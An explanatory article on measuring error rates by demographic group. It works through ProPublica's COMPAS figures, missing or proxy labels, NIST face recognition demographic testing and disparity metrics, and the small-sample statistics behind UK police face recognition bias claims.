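# Reporting error rates by demographic group when there is no ground truth

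## What does a breakdown of errors by group show, and what does it need?

A disaggregated evaluation measures a system's performance separately for each group of people, such as women and men or older and younger patients. Researchers, companies and public agencies use these evaluations to find out whether a face recognition system, a medical risk score or a speech transcriber works worse for some people than for others. The results are usually error rates. An error is a mismatch between the system's output and the correct answer, called the ground truth. Sometimes evaluators know the correct answer for every case, as when NIST, the US standards agency, tests face recognition on photographs of people whose identities it knows. In other evaluations, they know the answer for only some cases, use a substitute for it, or cannot agree on what it is.

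COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. The counts below, from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, illustrate the arithmetic. "Flagged" means any score above the tool's "low" band.

| | Flagged | Rated low risk |
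|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, new arrest | 1,369 | 532 |
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 805 | 990 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 505 | 461 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 349 | 1,139 |

If, for now, we treat a new arrest as the true measure of whether someone reoffended, then the 805 Black defendants with a flag and no new arrest are false positives, and the 532 with a low rating and a new arrest are false negatives. The usual rates are all calculated from these eight numbers, but they have different denominators.

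| Rate | What it counts | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | flagged, out of those with no new arrest | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | rated low, out of those with a new arrest | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | new arrest, out of those flagged | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |
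| Selection rate | flagged, out of everyone | 2,174 / 3,696 = 59% | 854 / 2,454 = 35% |
| Base rate | new arrest, out of everyone | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Accuracy | right calls, out of everyone | 2,359 / 3,696 = 64% | 1,644 / 2,454 = 67% |

COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, and it was right 65% of the time across all 7,214 defendants, including those of other races. But a Black defendant with no new arrest was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have been flagged, and a white defendant who did have a new arrest was far more likely than a Black one to have been rated low risk. The accuracy figures don't show this difference because they count both kinds of mistake together.

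Averaging over people can also hide a gap between groups, especially when one group is small. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. If a test set has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, a system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is still 90% accurate overall.

### The threshold and the base rate

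Every rate in the second table except the base rate depends on the threshold, the score at or above which a person is flagged. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool labels 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica used a threshold of 5. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) give the general rule that a person with score *s* gets the decision 1 if *s* ≥ *c*, and 0 otherwise, where *c* is the threshold.

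Raising the threshold *c* produces fewer flags, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. The speed of each change depends on how a group's scores are distributed, so the gap between groups changes too. When ProPublica raised the threshold to 8 for the same tool and defendants, Black defendants with no new arrest went from about twice as likely as white ones to be falsely flagged to three times as likely. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and comparing two systems at different thresholds can be badly misleading.

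The base rate is a fact about the group, whatever the system does. It is the share of people who are truly positive, here those with a new arrest. It may or may not differ between groups: *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives diabetes as a disease with typically the same base rate in men and women, and prostate cancer as one where the rates differ. The base rate matters for reading the table because it feeds directly into the positive predictive value (PPV). Writing *p* for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

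PPV = (1 − FNR) × *p* / [(1 − FNR) × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)].

If two groups have the same false positive and false negative rates but different base rates, a flag will be right more often in the group where the condition is more common.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people without a new arrest and the second only among people with one. The PPV combines people with and without a new arrest, so it depends on the base rate. If both error rates stay at ProPublica's figures, correcting the base rate lowers the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%. The PPV row in the table above is therefore less reliable than the two rows before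 it.

### Where the practice came from

Medicine adopted breakdowns by group before machine learning did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to report clinical trial results by characteristics such as age, race and gender. From the early 2000s, face recognition researchers published results by lighting, pose, race, gender and age, but few people outside the field noticed.

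*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to include fair numbers of women and men with both darker and lighter skin. Microsoft's system was wrong on 6.3% of the faces. By gender, it was wrong on 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men; by skin type, it was wrong on 12.9% of darker and 0.7% of lighter faces. The full gap appeared only when the study crossed gender with skin type, which gave error rates of 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 0.0% for lighter-skinned men. Like the overall 6.3%, the 10.7% for women was an average over groups with different error rates. Across the three systems, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

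They also complained that the companies had fixed their thresholds and offered customers no way to adjust them. As a result, nobody outside the companies could see what the error rates would have been at a different threshold.

Shortly afterwards, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- or two-page document setting out its intended use and its results by group and by combination of groups. The card should state the decision threshold and why the developers chose it, and list false positive and false negative rates with confidence intervals. They wanted both rates because people want different things from a system. Those running a surveillance camera may care most about the people it misses, while those walking past it care about false alarms.

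In 2021, Barocas and colleagues wrote a guide to choosing which groups to compare, which metric and whose data to use, and whether to test a system in a laboratory or in use. They judged most of the well-known evaluations to be exploratory, meaning that they could reveal possible disparities but were too loosely controlled to prove them. Disaggregated evaluation has since become ordinary, especially in healthcare, and warnings about it have become more common. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data represent the population well.

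### What an evaluator has to have

To fill in a table like the one for COMPAS, an evaluator needs a true label for each case, each person's group, and enough cases in every group. Each of these takes work to get, and the evaluator can make mistakes with any of them.

ProPublica got its labels by matching defendants to county criminal records on name and date of birth. When it checked 400 matches at random, 3.75% were wrong. In *Gender Shades*, the true label was the gender that annotators perceived from each politician's name, title and photograph. That procedure is reasonable for members of parliament but would be much less reliable for strangers.

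To group defendants by race, ProPublica used the categories that the Broward County Sheriff's Office had recorded. Buolamwini and Gebru thought racial categories were too unstable for labelling photographs, because the categories change from country to country and cover a wide range of appearances. They had a dermatologist assign each face to one of six skin types instead. Many organisations hold no group data and have to ask for it, guess it or do without.

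As for group size, the two researchers built their own photo collection because the existing ones contained so few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 22 of the 500 subjects (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In a group that small, one more or one fewer error changes the error rate by about 4.5 percentage points. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that audits of small intersectional groups often flag violations that are essentially noise.

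An evaluator can collect more cases if there are too few, and can often ask people which group they belong to. Getting correct labels is harder. Barocas and colleagues say that their guide assumes access to ground truth. If the labels are wrong and there is no way to tell how or how much, they write, the evaluation's results will be "meaningless, no matter how carefully it was designed". That warning applies when the errors in the labels can't be identified. An evaluator who knows roughly how the labels go wrong, or for whom, may still be able to draw some conclusions.

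One row of the table, the selection rate, can be calculated without any labels because it needs only a count of flags and a count of people. Without the data on new arrests, we would still know that 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants and 854 of 2,454 white defendants were flagged, which gives rates of 59% and 35%. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out that this makes a disparity in decisions easier for the public to see than a disparity in errors, because the number of people in detention is on record but the number who would have committed no crime if released is not.

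The selection rate doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct calls. A tool that flagged exactly the people with a new arrest would have made no errors, yet it would have flagged 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones, a gap of twelve points. A tool could also flag equal shares of both groups and pick the wrong people in one of them. Measuring errors requires comparing the tool's flags with the label.

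### Four ways to be without the true label

Sometimes the true answer exists but nobody has checked it. If a man walks through a weapons scanner without setting it off, a search would show whether he had a knife. Guards search only the people who set off the alarm, so they learn how many alarms were false but not how many knives the scanner missed. Researchers call labels selective when a decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Lending is the standard example. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) describes how a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This case is harder than the scanner because the bank can't go back and check whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. At most, it can lend to some people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

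In other cases everyone has a label, but it records the wrong thing. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the outcome people care about, *Y*\*, from the proxy in the data, *Y*. Developers use the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, and supervisors' reviews in place of job performance. COMPAS has the same problem, so the assumption behind the first table fails. ProPublica's label was a new arrest, but a judge wants to know whether the person committed a new crime. Some of the 805 and the 349 "false positives" may have reoffended without getting caught. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the label is wrong more often for one group than for the other, and part of the gap in the table comes from that difference in policing.

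Competent people can also disagree about a label, as when moderators with the same instructions split on whether an online comment is toxic. Some of them may have misread a comment that has one right answer, or the comment may support both readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes tasks with a single true answer from tasks with several valid interpretations, and offers a statistical test for telling which kind a dataset resembles. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) notes that most evaluations of language models score each answer against a single "gold label", although some questions have more than one correct response. A system can then lose marks for a good answer, and a breakdown by group will count that answer as an error.

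Finally, the correct answer may be impossible to know. Schoeffer and colleagues studied 2,676 patients whom doctors had resuscitated after cardiac arrest. The outcome is known for 1,026 of them. The other 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support because they saw little hope of recovery. No further test or record can show whether those patients would have woken up if treatment had continued.

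The three researchers tried ten ways of filling in the missing outcomes, some of which used the judgement of an international panel of 38 specialists, and trained prediction models on the results. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, so those cases gave no reason to prefer one model over another. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%. The study did not compare demographic groups, but an error rate for women or for Black patients that included these 1,650 people would depend on which of the ten methods the evaluator chose.

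Real datasets often have more than one of these problems. The cardiac arrest records also have selective labels, because a doctor's decision determined which outcomes could be observed, and a panel of experts brought in to fill the gap may disagree among themselves. Pretrial risk scores usually combine a proxy with missing outcomes. A defendant who spends the whole period in jail cannot be rearrested, whatever he would have done if released.

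## How does NIST measure face recognition errors by group?

Face recognition is about as close as evaluators get to knowing the right answer in every case. A visa office files an applicant's photograph under that person's identity, and takes another if the applicant returns years later. Because both pictures are filed under the same identity, evaluators know they show one person, whatever score an algorithm gives them. NIST has millions of such photographs from visa, immigration, border and police records.

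Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them unaltered on photographs that the developers never see. NIST has published results by demographic group since 2017. The programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) for years. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency has since split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and a sister programme for other kinds of face analysis, such as estimating age. *Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, which do face analysis. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people kept citing it as evidence about recognition, although a gender classifier examines one photograph and a recognition algorithm compares two.

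### From two photographs to an error rate

NIST's basic test is one-to-one verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone lock or passport gate does. The algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold *T*, the system reports a match.

NIST assembles two sets of pairs. Genuine pairs are two photographs of one person, and impostor pairs are photographs of two different people. The identity records tell NIST which is which, and it runs the comparisons in random order so that the sequence gives nothing away. A genuine pair that scores below *T* is a false non-match. An impostor pair that scores *T* or more is a false match. The two rates are simple proportions:

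FNMR(*T*) = genuine pairs scoring below *T* / all genuine pairs

FMR(*T*) = impostor pairs scoring *T* or more / all impostor pairs

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is a false negative rate and the false match rate (FMR) is a false positive rate, both calculated over pairs of photographs instead of people. NIST calculates both rates separately for each group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* uses 50 groups for false matches, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For false non-matches, it uses region of birth.

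NIST reports both false match and false non-match rates because the two errors harm different people in different settings. At a phone lock, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. When a government checks visitors against a list of deportees, a false match puts a legitimate visitor under suspicion, and a false non-match lets a deportee through. Grother and colleagues found that most earlier reports gave only false negative rates.

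### Why impostors have to resemble the people they are compared with

If a tester paired different people at random, most pairs would be easy to tell apart. Almost any algorithm gives a low score to a man of 25 and a woman of 60 from another continent. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports results for one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics on men aged 20 to 35. It falsely matched two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550 comparisons, and a man born in Ghana with one born in Poland about once in a million. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing different people by age, sex and race gave false positive rates about 100 times higher than random pairing did.

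Random pairing can also rank the groups in the wrong order. For example, a database might contain 95% group A and 5% group B. The algorithm might falsely match 10 of every 100,000 comparisons between two members of A, 100 of every 100,000 between two members of B, and none between a member of A and a member of B. With random partners, 95% of comparisons for members of A are within their own group, so their false match rate is 9.5 per 100,000. Only 5% of comparisons for members of B are within their own group, so their rate is 5 per 100,000. B then appears to have the lower error rate, even though the algorithm confuses its members with each other ten times as often.

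NIST pairs people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. The resulting error rate applies to an impostor who shares those three traits with the victim. It is therefore more relevant to someone using a borrowed passport, who can choose an owner similar to themselves, than to a stranger trying to unlock a lost phone.

### One threshold for everyone

For the false match tables, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, and applies that threshold to every group. Systems in use also apply one threshold to everyone, because they usually can't be reconfigured according to who is in the photograph.

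Many academic studies instead fixed the false match rate. They set each group's threshold to produce that rate, then compared the groups' false non-match rates. The made-up figures below illustrate the effect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold: false match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One threshold: false non-match rate | 2% | 1% |
| Separate thresholds: false match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
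| Separate thresholds: false non-match rate | 2% | 4% |

In a real system with one threshold, two different people from group B are falsely matched 100 times as often as two different people from group A, and genuine users from group B are rejected slightly less often. A study with separate thresholds would report no difference in false matches, because its thresholds are set to remove that difference. It would also report that genuine users from group B are rejected twice as often, which is the opposite of what happens in the real system.

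Researchers still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, partly to compare their results with older ones. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) includes such figures but calls them overly optimistic about fairness and urges other researchers to stop using them.

### The 2019 study and the figures since

For its 2019 study, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. In US mugshots, American Indians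 had the highest rates.

Some algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that the faces in the training data affect these error rates, but Grother and colleagues did not train any algorithms or test for causes.

False negative rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than 3, and which group had the highest rate depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Police take mugshots with a set-up designed for all skin tones, while border officers have less time and worse light. The mugshot result may have had little to do with race, since the groups could have differed in how many years passed between photographs.

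The researchers refused to average results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A police force or an airline normally uses one algorithm, so it needs the figures for that one.

NIST's more recent figures show that gaps in false positives can still be very large. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives results for the same Innovatrics algorithm at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women was more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

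Some algorithms have much smaller gaps between groups than others. In NIST's tests of searches through a database, one algorithm gave false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while another algorithm's rate for every group was at most 3 times its rate for Eastern European women. NIST says that the leading algorithms are very accurate but that their error rates generally differ between groups, and that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019. Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) that the ranking of algorithms had changed in the latest results but the disparities remained.

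### Turning many rates into one number

Comparing hundreds of algorithms is impractical when each has 50 rates, so NIST adds summary measures. In 2022 it published NIST IR 8429, a report on the possible measures. When the draft appeared, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* noted that bias had fallen but that it was hard to say by how much.

Suppose four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32 per 100,000. The arithmetic mean of these rates is 9.75 per 100,000, and the geometric mean is 4 per 100,000, since 4 is the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 32.

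| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst over best | 32 / 1 | 32 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 32 / 9.75 | 3.3 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 32 / 4 | 8 |
| Gini coefficient | 15.8 / (2 × 9.75) | 0.81 |

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. The formula takes the average difference between two groups' rates over all six pairs of groups, here 15.8, and divides it by twice the mean rate. A result of 0 means equal rates, and 1 means one group has all the errors. Some versions of the formula leave out a correction for the small number of groups and would give 0.61 for the same rates, so two Gini figures are comparable only if they come from the same version.

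Worst over best is the easiest measure to explain and the least stable, because it depends on the smallest rate, which is estimated from the fewest errors. If four groups have error rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32 per 100, raising the best group's rate from 1 to 2 halves worst over best from 32 to 16. Worst over geometric mean falls only from 8 to 6.7, and the Gini coefficient from 0.81 to 0.77. All three measures improve even though one group is worse off and none is better off. All of these measures also ignore the overall level of error, so rates a thousand times lower would give the same results.

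Two earlier proposals combined false matches and false non-matches in one score. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel's Fairness Discrepancy Rate takes the largest gap between groups in each error rate, averages the two gaps with chosen weights, and subtracts the result from 1. NIST's Inequity Rate divides the highest group's rate by the lowest for each type of error, raises each ratio to a chosen power, and multiplies the results. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) found both scores hard to interpret in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*.

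The four made-up rates show why. If the false non-match rates run from 1% to 3% and the two kinds of error are weighted equally, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is 1 − (0.5 × 0.00031 + 0.5 × 0.02), or 0.9898. Removing the 32-fold gap in false matches would raise the score only to 0.9900, because false matches are so rare that even a huge relative gap is a tiny absolute difference. The Inequity Rate does reflect the gap, at √(32 × 3) = 9.8, but it has no upper limit and can't be calculated if one group has no false matches. Howard and colleagues proposed a measure based on the Gini coefficient instead. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it met their criteria for interpretability better than its predecessors. The Gini coefficient and worst over geometric mean are now the two summary measures on NIST's leaderboard for database searches, and the international standard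 ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires both.

Standard measures can still rank algorithms differently. An algorithm with error rates of 1, 30, 31 and 32 has the same worst-to-best ratio, 32, as the one with the four rates above. But it looks much fairer by the ratio of worst to geometric mean (2.4 against 8) and by the Gini coefficient (0.33 against 0.81), because three of its groups have similarly high error rates. A buyer who wants fewer people to face a high error rate would prefer the first algorithm.

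In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness metrics on real systems and also found that different metrics can lead to different conclusions. They think the right choice depends on the type of bias being assessed. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, described the finding as showing that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. This is a concern for certifiers because a company that can choose its metric after seeing the results can often choose a flattering one.

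Two other papers also show that bias metrics can disagree. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a separate paper despite its similar title, proposes an index of how much the metrics contradict each other about one model. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) shows that the ranking of five face recognition classifiers changes with the measure of bias. The choice between subtracting and dividing error rates can also matter. Rates of 1% and 2% are closer together than 10% and 12% if we subtract, but further apart if we divide.

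### Searching a whole database

Police forces and border agencies often search for one face in a gallery of thousands or millions, rather than checking whether two photographs match. A search for someone who is not in the gallery is a false positive if the system returns anyone at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that produce a false positive.

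A search gives the algorithm as many chances to make a mistake as there are people in the gallery. If the algorithm simply compares the new photograph with each stored one, NIST (2022) gives an approximate formula for a person from group *i*:

FPIR*ᵢ* ≈ Σ*ⱼ* FMR*ᵢⱼ* × *nⱼ*

Here *nⱼ* is the number of gallery entries from group *j*, and FMR*ᵢⱼ* is the rate at which the algorithm confuses people from groups *i* and *j*. NIST illustrates the formula with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery has about a 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20% chance of a false positive, and a search for a man who isn't in it has about a 0.8% chance. The false match rate is 100 times as high for women as for men, but a false positive in a search is only 25 times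 as likely because the gallery has a quarter as many women as men.

So the FPIR depends partly on who is in the gallery. NIST's test gallery has 94,115 women from East Asia, 27,994 from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa. Dividing each group's FPIR by its number of people in the gallery shrinks the 200-fold gap for East Asian women to about 60-fold. In another NIST example, West African women had 19 times the FPIR of Eastern European women, and the same correction raises that to about 50 times. NIST warns that buyers can use its table of FPIRs to compare algorithms on this gallery but can learn little from it about other galleries. The correction fails for algorithms that adjust scores to the gallery or skip most of the comparisons, so NIST has to test those by running actual searches. Some of them keep false positives stable across groups.

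Mistakes in the identity records can also cause apparent false matches in searches. Grother gives the example of one person filed under two identities. If an algorithm correctly finds that person under the second identity, the test counts a false positive. If 1 in 1,000 of the people listed as absent from the gallery were really in it under another identity, the measured FPIR would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. An error of that size would matter, because NIST sets the threshold in its demographic search test to give Eastern European women an FPIR of 0.2%. If duplicate files were more common for one nationality, perhaps because clerks spell its names in several ways, part of the measured gap would come from the records.

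Twins also cause high scores, but their records are correct and the false matches are real. The group labels contain mistakes too. About a thousand of the 349,746 people in the gallery are listed under both sexes, because of a typing error or a change in what they reported.

### Birthplaces and good photographs

Only the mugshots in the 2019 study came with a record of race. For the other photos, NIST used country of birth, and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration so that birthplace would be a reasonable guide to ancestry. This excludes countries such as France, Britain and the United States. A rate for people born in West Africa is only indirect evidence about Black people born in London. It also combines many peoples, since Nigeria alone has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and others. Because the regions in the search test are far apart, cross-group false matches are rarer than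 they would be in a city where many people have mixed ancestry.

Critics have also said that NIST's photographs are too good. Most are well-lit portraits, and none of those in the 2019 study came from the internet or surveillance video. NIST replies that this criticism assumes high error rates require poor photographs, whereas false positive rates differ between groups even in excellent ones. This is a good answer to the claim that poor photography causes the gaps, but a police force can't use it to predict how large the gaps will be on its own footage. NIST accepts that poor photographs raise false negative rates, and that they may widen or narrow the gaps in false positive rates, depending on the algorithm. Grother's 2026 examples include a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that received a high similarity score when compared with a different person's face.

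### The Police National Database

British police forces search a suspect's picture against more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They search stored images after an event, which is separate from the live cameras that some forces use in the street. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the search algorithm by ethnicity and sex. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a low threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 4 false positives if all those people were white, 550 if all were Black, and 990 if all were Black women.

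The false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects at one threshold setting, but the ratio depends on the threshold. With no threshold, every search returns candidates, so every group has an FPIR of 100% and the ratio is 1. With a high enough threshold, no group has any false positives. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported that the ministry had admitted the technology was more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people "on some settings". That qualification is fair as long as police forces were not using those settings.

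A higher threshold also makes the police miss some correct matches. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to keep using the version known to be biased. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that the ICO had not been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. A small test can miss a large gap, so how reassuring this result is depends on how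 many people from each group were tested.

### What the method owes to recorded identity

NIST needs identity records to sort its pairs of photographs into genuine pairs, which show the same person, and impostor pairs, which show different people. The counts of each are the denominators for its two error rates. The records cover everyone in the test, whether or not an algorithm would have matched them. Any two different people make an impostor pair, so the 8.49 million people in the 2019 study could form about 36 trillion such pairs. This lets NIST measure errors as rare as one in a million, even when it divides the results by age, sex and region. Genuine pairs are much scarcer because they require a second photograph of the same person.

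The weapons scanner has nothing comparable, because no combination of files can establish that a passer-by is unarmed. Its evaluators can still follow NIST in applying one threshold to everyone, keeping false alarms separate from whatever they learn about misses, comparing groups under similar conditions, and publishing the rates behind any summary measure. But a Gini coefficient calculated from rates based on bad labels will look as precise as one based on good labels.

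## How sure can a figure for a small group be?

Police forces that use live face recognition have much less data than NIST, which has trillions of pairs of photographs. Their cameras compare each passing face with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alert officers to a possible match. False alerts are so rare that it is hard to tell whether one group gets more of them than another.

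*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports 4 false alerts by the Essex Police system in 2,586,230 scanned faces, or about 1 in 650,000. The true rate could be quite different, because chance could easily have made the count two or seven. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. For a count of 4, the standard interval runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 250,000. The millions of faces don't narrow this range in relative terms. Its upper limit is about nine times its lower limit, as it would be for four errors in 2,600 faces.

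The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. In Essex, three of the four false alerts came between 18 and 26 August 2025, one of them from a tiny image file that the system should have rejected. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the calculated one.

When there are no errors, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives a company figure of no false matches in 353,000 faces after the force restarted its cameras in April 2026. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 118,000, or 1 in 5,900 for a group that made up 5% of those faces. The clean record also doesn't show that the system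 has improved, because at the old rate there was a 58% chance of getting through 353,000 faces without a false alert.

### Ten false alerts in London

Live facial recognition cameras in London scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. Officers spoke to six of the ten people and arrested none of them. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten were Black. The force's annual report noted that the sample was very small and called any demographic imbalances "not statistically significant". In response, the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the high share of Black people "disturbing".

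To check the force's claim, suppose that the system falsely flags Black people and everyone else at the same rate. Each false alert then involves a Black person with probability *s*, the share of Black people among those scanned. The chance that eight or more of ten false alerts involve Black people is

P = 45*s*⁸(1 − *s*)² + 10*s*⁹(1 − *s*) + *s*¹⁰.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if this chance, the p-value, is below 5%.

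| Share of Black people among those scanned | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 if rates are equal | Black people's false alert rate, as a multiple of everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 9.3 |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 2.7 |

The force's claim holds on this test only if about half or more of the people scanned were Black. A two-sided test, which also allows for an imbalance in the other direction, lowers that share to about 44%.

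Neither the force's announcement nor the BBC's article gives the share or names the test. The force immediately deletes the biometrics of people who pass without an alert, so the share would be hard to reconstruct. Research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations, such as Thornton Heath (40%), Northumberland Park (36%) and Deptford High Street (34%). Even if everyone scanned had come from a population like Thornton Heath's, the imbalance would be significant.

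Residents and passers-by are different populations, though. The force also used its cameras at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Afro-Caribbean culture, and a large crowd there could have raised the overall share. According to South West Londoner, the force's report says the number of alerts differs between groups because of where it sends the cameras, mainly crime hotspots. That may be right, but testing whether it explains the false alerts would require the same missing figure.

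Even if the imbalance was not statistically significant, the rates could still be far apart. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false alerts that involve Black people runs from 44% to 97%. If half of those scanned were Black, then by that interval their false alert rate could be from 0.8 to 39 times everyone else's.

If 40% of the people scanned were Black and their underlying rate of false alerts was double everyone else's, a test on ten false alerts would have only about a 13% chance of finding a significant difference. This chance is called the test's statistical power. Raising it to 80%, a common target, would take about 50 false alerts. In a later statement, the Metropolitan Police counted 12 in a year, so collecting 50 would take about four years.

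### Seven false matches in a street test

The force has also relied on a test of its NEC software that the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023. About 400 volunteers walked past cameras in London and Cardiff some 4,000 times. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* explains that the watchlist had 178,000 images, about 20 times the usual number, to produce enough alerts to analyse. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones had a false positive. At 0.6 and above, the differences were not significant. The police forces' own summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, says fairly carefully that there are settings at which the differences between groups are not significant.

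Pete Fussey, a sociologist who has advised the British government on police face recognition, objected that the force was publicly claiming much more than that. He said its conclusions rested on "just seven false matches", too few for a general claim about a system that scans millions of people. Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* adds that all seven were of people from ethnic minorities. The police called the technology "reliable and effective" and cited more than 1,000 arrests and an error rate below 1 in 33,000, but none of this addresses Fussey's point about the sample.

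The force uses a threshold of 0.64, at which the test produced no false positives. But only 111 of the volunteers were Black, so by the rule of three, up to 2.7% of Black people could get a false alert in ten passes at that threshold. With a watchlist of the usual size, the limit would be about 0.13%, because fewer images mean fewer chances of a false match. That limit is reassuring about the overall level of error, but it provides almost no evidence about whether error rates are equal between groups.

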